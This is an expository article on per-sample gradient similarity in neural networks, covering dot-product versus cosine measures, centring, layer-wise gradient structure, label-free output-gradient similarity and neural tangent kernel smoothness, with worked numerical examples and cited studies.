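# Input Similarity and Per-Sample Gradient Similarity in Neural Networks

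## Per-sample gradients and how they are compared

Per-sample gradient similarity measures how similarly two training examples would change a neural network's parameters. Researchers use it to study why networks do well on data outside their training set, to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and to choose what a model should train on next. In all of this work, they face the question of whether examples that look alike or mean the same thing also have similar gradients.

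### From a model to a per-sample gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and produces a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the correct answer, called the label, and gives worse predictions higher scores. For a language model, the label is the next token. Tokens are the word fragments in which these models read text.

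Training lowers the loss, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, scales the size of the move.

A per-sample gradient is the gradient of the loss on one training example with respect to the model's parameters. A training step normally uses a batch of examples and averages their per-sample gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that examples interact in gradient descent only through this averaged update. They base their account of generalisation on coherence, which describes whether the gradients reinforce or cancel one another when averaged.

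The smallest case is a model with one parameter, f(x) = wx, with w = 1 and loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (wx − y)x. Example A has x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2, so the error is −4 and the gradient is −8. A gradient descent step with learning rate η = 0.01 raises w from 1 to 1.08 and lowers the loss on A from 8 to about 7.37.

The step on A also changes the loss on other examples. Example B has x = 1 and y = 3, which gives a gradient of −2, and the step lowers its loss from 2 to about 1.84. Example C has the same input as B but the label 0, which gives a gradient of +1, and the step raises its loss from 0.5 to about 0.58.

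### What a step on one example does to another

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Write g(z) for the gradient on example z at the current parameters. A gradient descent step on z changes the parameters by −η g(z). For any small change Δ in the parameters, the loss on another example z′ changes by about g(z′)·Δ, where the dot stands for the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add everything up). Putting the step in for Δ gives

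change in loss on z′ ≈ −η g(z)·g(z′).

For A and B the formula predicts −0.01 × (−8) × (−2) = −0.16, and the true change is −0.157. For A and C it predicts +0.08, and the true change is +0.083.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, an attribution method based on this identity. The error it ignores is of order η², so halving the learning rate cuts that error to about a quarter. In a test on a 240,000-parameter network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each update had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change across 100 test images. This is strong support for a small network, but a larger step or a more sharply curved loss would make the prediction less accurate.

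Two adjustments bring the identity closer to real training. First, in a batch of b examples, each example contributes its own term divided by b. Second, most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares, so the step no longer points along the raw gradient. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for selecting training data, therefore replace g(z) with the step Adam would take on z and leave g(z′) unchanged. As a result, the effect of z on z′ may differ from the effect of z′ on z.

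With two parameters, gradients become arrows that one can draw. Suppose g(z) = (3, 4) and η = 0.01.

| Gradient on z′ | Relation to g(z) | Dot product | Cosine | Predicted change in loss on z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | nearly aligned | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | nearly opposed | −24 | −0.96 | +0.24 |

Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent of z′, and one with a negative score an opponent. An example is always its own proponent, because the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length.

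### Dot product or cosine

The cosine in the table is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. The attribution software library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the dot product as Grad-Dot and the cosine as Grad-Cos.

The dot product and cosine similarity can disagree about which example is closer. Suppose g(z) = (3, 4) and two other examples have gradients (10, 0) and (0.4, 0.3). The dot products with g(z) are 30 and 2.4, so the first example ranks closer, but the cosines are 0.6 and 0.96, so the second does. A step on z would lower the loss more on the first example, while a step on the second example would move the parameters in almost the same direction as a step on z, but by much less.

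The choice between the dot product and the cosine therefore depends on what makes a gradient long, which often has little to do with how the examples relate. One cause is poor fit, because the error multiplies the whole gradient, as it did in the one-parameter model. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that an example's gradient becomes negligible once the network fits it, while a wrongly labelled example can keep a large one. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) justifies preferring the cosine on the grounds that a dot product overstates the influence of such outliers.

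Text length also affects gradient size, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. With a summed loss, longer texts tend to have larger gradients. Xia and colleagues averaged over tokens, as is common, and found that shorter responses had larger gradients. The dot product therefore heavily favoured short examples, and a model trained on the selected data did markedly worse, so they switched to cosine similarity.

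The cosine ignores the amount of change. Two examples that the model already predicts almost perfectly can have a cosine of 0.9, even though training on either would barely change the model. The cosine can still serve as a prediction. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank candidates against a fixed target, which orders them by how much they lower the target's loss per unit of distance that the parameters move.

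### The direction that all examples share

Another weakness of both measures is that the gradients of unrelated examples may share a large component, because some adjustments would help the model on nearly everything. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) models a document's gradient as a sum of three parts: an average shared by all documents, a part due to the document's meaning, and a part due to its wording and format. Only the last two can differ between documents.

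The centred cosine of two gradients is their cosine after subtracting the average gradient over typical examples, a step called centring. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The original cosine was high only because both gradients contain the average.

The shared part of the gradients matters more when comparing batches than when comparing single examples. Zhang and colleagues drew random batches of 128 examples from a pool of instruction data and compared the batches' gradients, for four language models and five target tasks. Two random batches had a median cosine of 0.81, though nothing related them except the pool they came from. Averaging 128 gradients cancels most of what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. If the peculiar parts were independent and of similar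 size, a cosine of 0.81 between batches would correspond to only about 0.03 between two single examples. A raw cosine of 0.3 could therefore be notable for two examples but not for two batches.

Centring also changes the meaning of the similarity score. If one subtracts the average gradient from g(z) alone, the dot product with g(z′) predicts how much more a step on z would help z′ than a step on an average example. For a fixed z′, this shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so the ranking by dot product stays the same, though a ranking by cosine can change. A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the raw cosine and compare it with a baseline, as Kazdan and colleagues do in their experiments with pairs of unrelated documents.

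### Four things that go by the name of similarity

The word "similar" covers at least four different measurements in this literature, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Distance between raw inputs compares the data as stored, for example pixel by pixel. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) consider it a poor guide even to how images look to people, because a small shift or rotation can change the distance greatly. Lexical overlap, the counterpart for text, counts shared words or word sequences. Xia and colleagues compare their gradient method with a baseline called BM25, a search-engine scoring rule that gives rare shared words more weight.

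Embedding similarity is meant to compare examples by meaning. A separate network, an encoder, turns each example into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how close they are. A German translation of an English page shares few words with the original, but a good encoder should give the two pages similar vectors. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million web documents this way to find near-duplicates. Charpiat and colleagues object that such a measure reflects the encoder, which is usually not the network under study, and that the choice of which layer's output to use as the vector is arbitrary.

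Gradient similarity compares how two examples would change the parameters of the network being trained, so the same pair can score high in one model and low in another. Kazdan and colleagues call two documents effective duplicates for a model, at its current parameters, if the cosine of their gradients is close enough to 1. A page and its translation might be effective duplicates for a large model but not for a small one.

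The score also changes during training, so it depends on the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from some point in the run. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the training images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs when they used the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks when they used the 150th. They suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

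The loss gradient also depends on the label. Examples B and C above had identical inputs, yet their gradients had opposite signs. Charpiat and colleagues consider this dependence a defect. They argue that late in training on noisy labels, the remaining error is mostly label noise and points in random directions, and so does the loss gradient. They instead compare gradients of the network's output, which are computed without the label or loss. Output gradients are better for measuring whether a network treats two inputs alike, but predicting how training on one example will change the loss on another requires the label.

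### Computing and compressing the gradients

Ordinary training software adds the gradients of a batch together and returns only the average. The simplest way to get each example's gradient is to run the examples through the model one at a time, but this underuses hardware built to process many at once. *Per-sample-gradients* (2023), a tutorial for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, reports that this method took 101.94 milliseconds for 64 small images, compared with 8.60 milliseconds for a vectorised version that processes them together.

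Memory then replaces speed as the obstacle. *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021) describes a library for privacy-preserving training, which has to limit the size of each example's gradient separately. The paper calculates that a batch of b examples needs memory for b gradients, where normal training needs memory for one. Each gradient has one entry per model parameter. Zhang and colleagues put a single gradient at 6.2 gigabytes for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

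Training fewer parameters produces gradients with fewer entries. LoRA does this during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on fewer examples and for a narrower purpose. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Xia and colleagues report that for Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the LoRA gradient is less than 2% of the model's size. The similarity of two LoRA gradients reflects how two examples would change the added matrices, which need not match how they would change the full model.

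The other way is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to reduce its d entries to a smaller number, k. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) draws the matrix entries from a normal distribution scaled by 1/√k. It relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that, if k is large enough, such a projection very probably changes the distances among a set of vectors by no more than a small factor. Dot products are also approximately preserved, with an error proportional to the product of the two gradients' lengths. With k = 8,192, the size that both Xia and Zhang use, the cosine of two nearly orthogonal gradients has random noise of about 0.01, which is too small to matter when looking for strong matches but can obscure differences of similar size.

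Xia and colleagues tested the effect of projection size on selecting fine-tuning data. The average score on three benchmarks was 45.2 for data picked at random, 48.4 for data selected with 1,024 numbers per gradient, and 49.7 with 8,192. These were single runs, but the 1,024-number projection kept most of the gain over random selection.

The projection matrix can itself be too big to store. *Traceprop* (2026) gives its size as tens of gigabytes for all layers of a model with a billion parameters. Because a layer's gradient is a product of two much smaller pieces, the pieces can be projected separately to avoid this problem. On average, the dot product of two gradients compressed this way still equals the dot product of the original gradients.

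### Where a per-sample gradient does not exist

All of the above assumes that the loss on an example depends only on that example and the parameters. Batch normalisation, a standard component of many image classifiers, breaks this assumption. During training it rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Wu and Johnson (2021) stress in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that its output therefore depends on how the examples are grouped. The loss and gradient for a photograph of a cat change when the other images in its batch change. Yousefpour and colleagues conclude that mixing examples in this way makes it "impossible to define a per-sample gradient", and their library rejects models that contain such layers.

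Freezing the mean and variance at fixed values restores a well-defined gradient, but of a somewhat different function from the one used in training, and the difference can be large. When *Sven* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser, froze them while training the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, performance dropped severely. Language models mostly use layer normalisation, which avoids this problem because it works within a single example.

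## How an input and its label together set the gradient

An example's input determines the activations, the numbers a network passes forward from layer to layer. Its label affects the error signals, which training computes backward from the loss. Within one layer, the gradient is the product of the activations and the error signals, so one can work out when similar inputs will have similar gradients.

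### The gradient of one layer

A linear layer multiplies a vector of incoming activations, a, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce its outputs, s = Wa. If the weight W_ij rises by a small amount, output i rises by that amount times a_j, and no other output changes. Let δ_i be the rate at which the loss rises with output i. The vector δ is the layer's error signal, and the gradient for a single weight is

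∂loss/∂W_ij = δ_i a_j.

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives the pattern as "gradient = error × input". The entries for all the weights form a table of products, known as the outer product of δ and a. The dot product of two such tables, one per example, separates into two ordinary dot products, and dividing by the lengths gives the same result for cosines:

g·g′ = (δ·δ′)(a·a′)

cos(g, g′) = cos(δ, δ′) × cos(a, a′).

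The gradient cosine is therefore high only when both factors are high. Two examples with an activation cosine of 0.9 and an error cosine of 0.5 have a gradient cosine of only 0.45. Many layers receive activations that are never negative, because the ReLU function before them replaces negative numbers with zero. In those layers cos(a, a′) cannot be negative, so the error signals alone determine whether the gradient cosine is positive or negative.

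The identity also saves computation, because training already produces a and δ for every example. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compute the gradient dot products in a batch without building any per-sample gradients. This made its attribution method more than 30 times faster on a small language model, and only slightly slower than ordinary training. The shortcut applies to raw gradients, so *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates Adam's rescaling in order to use it.

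### The last layer, with numbers

The error signal is simplest at the last layer, where a classifier produces one score per class and a language model produces one score per possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The error signal is then p − e, where e is 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. Other losses give a different error signal, but the gradient keeps its product form. *ResRL* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, proves this for any loss that is a differentiable function of the scores.

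Suppose two examples reach the last layer of a two-class model with activations h = (1, 2) and h′ = (1.1, 1.9), whose cosine similarity is 0.998. The table shows how similar the two gradients are for different predictions and labels, with the activations held fixed.

| Prediction for both examples | Labels | Error signals | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | A and A | (−0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4) | 1.57 | +0.998 |
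| (0.6, 0.4) | A and B | (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.6) | −2.35 | −0.998 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | A and A | (−0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.001 | +0.998 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | A and B | (−0.01, 0.01) and (0.99, −0.99) | −0.10 | −0.998 |

The inputs are nearly identical in every row, but changing one label reverses the sign of the cosine. Once the model fits both examples, their gradients almost vanish and the dot product drops by a factor of 1,600, while the cosine stays the same. In the last row, the model confidently predicts A for an example labelled B, perhaps mistakenly, and that example's gradient is almost 100 times as long as the other example's.

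The complete reversal happens only with two classes, where the two entries of the error signal always sum to zero, so the signal always lies on the same line. With V classes and a model that gives each the same probability, the error signals of two examples with different labels have a cosine similarity of −1/(V − 1). This is −0.11 for ten classes and practically zero for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, where different labels therefore make the gradients nearly orthogonal.

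Two examples with different labels can still have aligned gradients if the model makes the same mistake on both. Suppose it predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) for two images whose labels are the first and the second class. The error signals are (−0.95, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.05, −0.95, 0.9), with a cosine of 0.42. The cosine is positive because a gradient descent step on either image lowers the score of the third class.

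### How fit changes the influence of neighbours

As a model fits an example, the example's gradient shrinks, and so does its effect on similar examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, studies how this affects a wrongly labelled example. The experiment tracked a four-layer network's predictions throughout training on artificial data in three classes, each scattered around its own centre.

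The network's predictions for examples near the centre of their class moved straight to the correct label. Its prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the class of the example's neighbours, then turned and ended at the example's own, wrong label. Early in training, each correctly labelled neighbour's gradient was about as large as the mislabelled example's, and there were more neighbours. As the network fitted the neighbours, their error signals shrank, and the example's own label came to have the larger effect on its prediction. The inputs did not change, so the change in how much the examples influenced each other came from the error signals.

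### Hidden layers and the whole network

In a hidden layer, each unit's error signal is a weighted sum of the next layer's error signals, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. It therefore depends on the label, the prediction, the weights above and which units the input has switched on, so two examples with the same label can have quite different error signals in a hidden layer. But for identical inputs, backpropagation applies the same linear function to the output layer's error signal, so reversing the sign of that signal reverses the sign of every layer's gradient.

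The word-embedding layer, the first layer of a language model, isolates the contribution of the error signal. It stores one vector per word (or token), so it is a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current word and 0 for every other. The activation factor is 1 when two positions hold the same word and 0 otherwise, so only words that occur in both texts contribute to the dot product. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) examines the word "not" in a few invented examples where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

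Two examples both used "not" to negate the verb "like" and had the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence followed from the first. The dot product of their gradients for "not" was 0.34. It was −0.12 when one of the labels was "contradiction" instead, and −0.05 when one example used the word in the phrase "not only". The word was the same in every example, so its context and the label account for the differences. The examples were made by hand, so they provide little evidence of how often the pattern holds.

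The dot product of two gradients over the whole network is the sum of the layers' dot products. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the layers' cosines, with most weight on layers where both gradients are long. These cosines can differ a good deal between layers. In a small news classifier, Yeh and colleagues found that the gradients of two test examples had an average cosine of 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. They attribute the rise to logic that examples share in the later layers. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be unusually high in that model's first layer but ordinary in its last.

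There is another way to divide up the whole network, which puts the label in one place. Let δ now be the error signal at the last layer only, and let K(x, x′) be the table of dot products between the output gradients of x and those of x′, one row and one column per output. Then

g·g′ = δᵀ K(x, x′) δ′,

where δᵀ is δ written as a row. K depends on the inputs and the parameters but not on the labels. Theorists call it the tangent kernel and have studied it most in very wide networks.

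*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* illustrates the role of K with handwritten digits. One exaggerated training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" for an image of a 9, which looks somewhat like a 4, but barely changed the prediction for a 0. In this case K matched how a person would judge the resemblance between the images, and the error signal from the 4 determined which answer became more probable.

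### Texts, where the same weights serve every token

A language model applies the same weight matrices at every position in a text. The gradient of one layer is then a sum of outer products, one per token, and the dot product of two texts' gradients becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens, as Wang and colleagues derive:

g·g′ = Σ_t Σ_u (a_t·a′_u)(δ_t·δ′_u),

where t runs over the tokens of one text and u over those of the other. Two texts of 1,000 tokens have a million such pairs in every layer. Each pair contributes according to the same rule as before, and the order of the tokens matters only through its effect on the activations and error signals.

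At the last layer, the largest terms come from pairs of positions with similar activations and the same correct next token, where the model predicted that token badly. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues, who use last-layer gradients to select training data, write a text's gradient as a weighted sum of per-token terms. Some models also use the last-layer matrix to embed the input, which makes the activations depend on it, so the formula counts only the matrix's use in producing scores.

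The tidy product of cosines does not survive this summation. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026), a paper on choosing examples to train from, rewrites the double sum as

g·g′ = K K′ [(ā·ā′)(δ̄·δ̄′) + R],

where K and K′ are here the numbers of tokens, a bar marks an average over a text's tokens, and R collects what the averages miss. R disappears if activations and error signals do not vary together within either text. If they do, the averages can mislead badly. Take a text of two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and error signals +1 and −1. The average error is zero, so the product of averages is zero, but the gradient is (1, −1). Comparing two texts by their average activations therefore may not show how similar their gradients are.

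The factor K K′ also explains why text length has a strong effect. Suppose that 1% of the squared length of every token's gradient comes from a part common to all tokens, and that the rest is independent from token to token. When the gradients are summed over tokens, the common parts add up and the independent parts partly cancel. Averaging divides this sum by the number of tokens.

| Tokens per text | Gradient length, summed loss | Gradient length, averaged loss | Cosine of two unrelated texts |
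|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

A single token's gradient has length 1 here. In the averaged column, short responses have larger gradients, as Xia and colleagues saw. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains the cosine in that method as a way to keep long answers from dominating, but with an averaged loss it mainly keeps short ones from dominating.

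The last column shows that the gradients of long texts can have a high cosine for the same reason that the gradients of random batches do. The 1% is an assumption, and changing it changes the numbers, but the cosine rises with text length for any common part above zero. Comparing texts of very different lengths therefore requires either a baseline of unrelated texts with matching lengths or a centred cosine.

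### A similarity that leaves out the label

Because of the error signal, gradient similarity depends on both how the network treats two inputs and how wrong it currently is about each. Charpiat and colleagues wanted to measure only how the network treats the inputs. For a network f with a single output, they start by asking how much the output at an input x′ changes if training changes the output at another input x by a small amount ε.

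The smallest parameter change that raises f(x) by ε is ε∇f(x)/|∇f(x)|², where ∇f(x) is the output gradient at x. To first order, this change raises f(x′) by ε times

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / |∇f(x)|².

If k is near 1, changing one output changes the other by almost the same amount, and if k is near 0, changing one barely affects the other. The measure is not symmetric. For the model f(x) = wx + b, whose output gradient is (x, 1), raising the output at x = 1 by 0.1 raises the output at x = 3 by 0.2, but raising the output at x = 3 by 0.1 raises the output at x = 1 by only 0.04. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also define a symmetric version, which divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths instead of the square of one length. This gives the cosine of the angle between the output gradients, which is 0.89 in this example. For a network with several outputs, k is a matrix, which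 they reduce to one number between −1 and 1.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019) prove two theorems about this measure in *Supplementary materials for Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. One is that equal output gradients imply equal outputs if the last layer is linear, or linear followed by a standard activation function, and shares no weights. The derivative of a linear output with respect to each last-layer weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, so equal gradients mean that these activations are equal, and therefore that the outputs are too. A cosine of exactly 1 is also enough, because the derivative with respect to the bias of a linear last layer (b in the example above) is always 1, which rules out gradients that differ only in length.

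The other theorem covers the rest of the network. If two inputs have equal output gradients and no weights are shared anywhere, then all "useful" activations, meaning those that would change the output if they changed, are also equal. The activations can again be recovered from the gradient, because dividing the derivative for a weight by the derivative for the same unit's bias gives the activation that the weight multiplies.

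Both implications run from gradients to activations and outputs, and neither holds in reverse. In f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = 0, the inputs 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same and give outputs of 0.01 and 0. The gradient of the output with respect to (w, b) is (0.01, 1) at the first input and (0, 0) at the second, because the ReLU is inactive there. Two inputs can therefore be similar and have similar outputs but very different gradients. The theorems also concern exact equality, so a gradient cosine similarity of 0.9 does not by itself guarantee anything about a particular activation.

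Weight sharing, as in language models and most image models, weakens the result further. Charpiat and colleagues note that in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, similar gradients imply only that the first-layer activations have similar averages over the image, weighted by their effect on the output. They regard this as appropriate, since a network that ignores an object's position should treat two images that differ only in that position as similar.

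The theorems do not hold for loss gradients. If the model fits two examples perfectly, both have a loss gradient of zero, so their gradients are equal even when their activations and outputs have nothing in common.

### What the label-free measure picks up

The measure depends on the function the network has learned, so the same inputs can be near neighbours in one task and far apart in another. Charpiat and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce sine waves of different frequencies from the same 2,048 equally spaced input points. They then counted each point's neighbours by adding up its similarities to all the other points. The count was proportional to 1/frequency, because the network must distinguish points for a faster wave that it can treat alike for a slower one.

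Another experiment rewarded the network during training for treating images of the same class as similar. This sped up early learning on handwritten digits but made little or no difference on CIFAR-10, whose classes are more varied. The paper suggests that it makes less sense to call all images in a CIFAR-10 class similar.

Output gradients take a lot of compute, since each input needs a separate one for every output of the network. Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev (2020), in *Neural Random Projection*, propose comparing only the activations of the last hidden layer, which needs no backward pass. They found that by that layer, a network trained on an easy task has discarded distinctions the task does not require, so they changed the training to preserve them. With those changes, they report results competitive with the gradient method at finding classes that the training labels had merged.

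### Learning accurate answers from inaccurate labels

Charpiat and colleagues developed their measure to explain how a network trained on badly aligned maps could learn to line up building outlines with the buildings in aerial photographs. They trained the network in three rounds and used it to correct its own training set after each one. On an image whose outlines people had aligned by hand, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5, about the best that the ambiguities of the task allow. The result was about as good when they added more noise to the training maps, so the network had not simply relied on a well-aligned minority.

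Their explanation is that the errors of similar examples cancel. If the same photograph appeared n times with n independently wrong labels, a network trained on squared error could do no better than predict the average label, whose typical error is smaller by a factor of √n. Real photographs do not repeat exactly, so the number of examples that count as the same depends on the network, and the output gradients supply the weights. When training has converged, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with the output gradient at x_i gives, for a single output,

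Σ_j (prediction_j − label_j) × ∇f(x_j)·∇f(x_i) = 0.

The weighted average of the predictions around x_i therefore equals the weighted average of the labels around it, and errors in the labels largely cancel. This equation also shows why the definition of similarity leaves out the loss. The difference between prediction and label appears as a separate factor, and including it in the similarity would have made the neighbourhoods depend on the label noise they were meant to average out.

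From the measured similarities, they estimated that averaging reduced the label noise to 0.02 of its original size, as much as averaging 2,500 copies of the same photograph would. That would shrink an 18-pixel error to less than half a pixel, so leftover noise cannot account for the final error of 3.5 pixels. This estimate assumes that label errors are independent and average to zero. A displacement shared by a whole neighbourhood of similar photographs would not cancel. Their equations also contain a term for the difference between the prediction for a photograph and the average prediction for its neighbours. This difference averaged 4.4 pixels, close to the remaining error.

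## How fast the gradient changes as the input changes

Averaging over similar photographs cancels label errors only if a small change to a photograph leaves its output gradient nearly the same. How small the change must be depends on how fast the gradient changes direction as the input changes. There is an exact formula for this rate in very wide networks with random weights, but for trained networks there are only measurements, mostly on small image classifiers.

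### The neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output,

f(x) = √(2/m) Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j·x),

where w_j holds the weights coming into unit j and v_j is the weight going out of it. Every weight starts as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and the factor √(2/m) keeps the output at a similar size whatever the width. The derivative of the output with respect to v_j is √(2/m) times the unit's activation, ReLU(w_j·x). The derivative with respect to w_j is √(2/m) v_j x when the unit is on, meaning that w_j·x is positive, and zero when it is off.

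The dot product of two inputs' output gradients is therefore a sum over units. As the width grows, the sum settles on a value that no longer depends on the random draw. This limit is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write it for inputs of length 1 as

κ(u) = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u),

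κ₀(u) = (π − θ)/π,

κ₁(u) = (u(π − θ) + sin θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians and u is its cosine.

The term u κ₀(u) comes from the first-layer weights. A unit contributes only if both inputs activate it, and κ₀ is twice the probability that they do. κ₀ therefore falls from 1 for identical inputs to 0 for opposite ones. The factor u appears because each active unit's gradient is a multiple of the input. The term κ₁(u) comes from the second-layer weights and is twice the average product of the two activations.

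Every gradient here has squared length κ(1) = 2, so the cosine between two gradients is κ(u)/2. The table gives this cosine for five angles. The gradient distances are between gradients scaled to length 1.

| Angle between inputs | Cosine of inputs | Cosine of gradients | Distance between inputs | Distance between gradients | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.999998 | 0.9997 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 13.5 |
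| 1° | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.017 | 0.077 | 4.4 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.958 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.16 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 0.92 |

Over this range, a smaller angle between two inputs always means that their gradients are closer together, and nothing else about the inputs matters. For images, this is the angle between their lists of pixel values. A small shift of an image can change this angle a lot, so it can also change the untrained network's gradient a lot.

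When two inputs are at right angles, their gradients still have a cosine similarity of 0.16. All of this similarity comes from the second layer, because ReLU activations are never negative, so their products have a positive average. This is a simple case of the shared component that centring removes.

### Why the ratio has no upper limit

The ratio in the last column of the table grows as the inputs approach each other. For small angles θ, it is close to 1/√(πθ), so making the angle 100 times smaller makes the ratio about ten times larger.

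A function is Lipschitz continuous if one constant limits this ratio for every pair of inputs. Bietti and Mairal prove that the map from input to gradient is not Lipschitz continuous, even for inputs of length 1. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that if two such inputs are a distance d apart, their unscaled gradients are at most √d + 2d apart. For small d the square root dominates, and a limit proportional to √d is known as 1/2-Hölder continuity. The distance between the gradients still shrinks to zero as the inputs converge, but halving a small d reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4. For inputs 1 degree apart, the guaranteed limit is 0.17 and the actual unscaled distance is 0.11.

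The gradient changes quickly because ReLU units in the first layer switch on or off as the input changes. When an input turns through an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the units switch, or one in 180 for a turn of 1 degree. Each switch changes that unit's part of the first-layer gradient from zero to a multiple of the input x, or back, however small the turn. These changes add up in the squared distance between the gradients, which therefore grows in proportion to θ, so the distance grows as √θ.

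The second-layer gradient has no such jumps, because a unit's activation changes continuously as the unit switches on or off. When only the second-layer weights are trainable, the distance between two gradients never exceeds the distance between the inputs. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest constant that can multiply the input distance in this bound. When its formula includes the factor of 2 that Bietti and Mairal use, the constant is 1, so the earlier bound cannot be tightened.

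Bietti and Mairal show that the rougher full kernel, which includes the contribution from training the first layer, can represent less smooth functions than the second-layer kernel and approximates Lipschitz functions at a faster rate. They describe this as a tradeoff between smoothness and approximation.

In a network of ordinary size, the gradient changes in steps. With 1,000 hidden units, an average of 0.56 units switch on or off between two inputs 0.1 degrees apart. For many such pairs no unit switches, and the gradients are almost identical. For others one unit switches, which typically changes the gradient by about 3% of its length. The square-root rule describes the average over many units or many pairs, so the gradient difference for a single pair of very close inputs may be larger or smaller than the rule predicts.

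### Deeper networks and smoother activations

Proofs for deeper networks give weaker guarantees. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with L hidden layers the kernel is Hölder continuous with exponent 2^(−L). With nine hidden layers the exponent is 1/512, which allows the kernel to change a great deal over a tiny distance. But this is a worst-case bound, obtained by multiplying together an exponent of 1/2 for each layer. Some degree of continuity is enough for the paper's argument, which uses it as a step towards showing that very wide networks behave like their kernel.

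The actual behaviour near identical inputs is much better. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, expand the kernel around that point and find the same form at every depth, with only the coefficient changing. For a network with ℓ layers of weights and a small angle θ, their expansion gives

cosine of gradients ≈ 1 − (ℓ − 1)θ/(2π).

For inputs 1 degree apart, the cosine between their gradients is 0.997 with two layers and about 0.975 with ten. The distance between the scaled gradients is three times as large in the ten-layer network, but it still shrinks in proportion to the square root of the distance between the inputs.

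Bietti and Mairal prove a similar square-root limit for convolutional networks. They also computed the exact kernel of a network with two hidden convolutional layers on images of handwritten digits and deformed copies of them. As the deformation grew from zero, the gradient distance from the original digit rose roughly as the square root of the deformation. With the kernel for training only the last layer, the distance rose more slowly, roughly in proportion to the deformation.

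Activations without a sharp corner avoid this problem. Bietti and Mairal prove that the map from input to gradient is Lipschitz continuous if the activation is twice differentiable and the average squares of its value, slope and curvature are finite. For softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), a rounded version of ReLU, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.75. The gradients also have length about 1.75, so after scaling to length 1 they are never further apart than the inputs. For inputs 0.1 degrees apart, the scaled gradients are at most 0.0017 apart, compared with 0.024 for ReLU.

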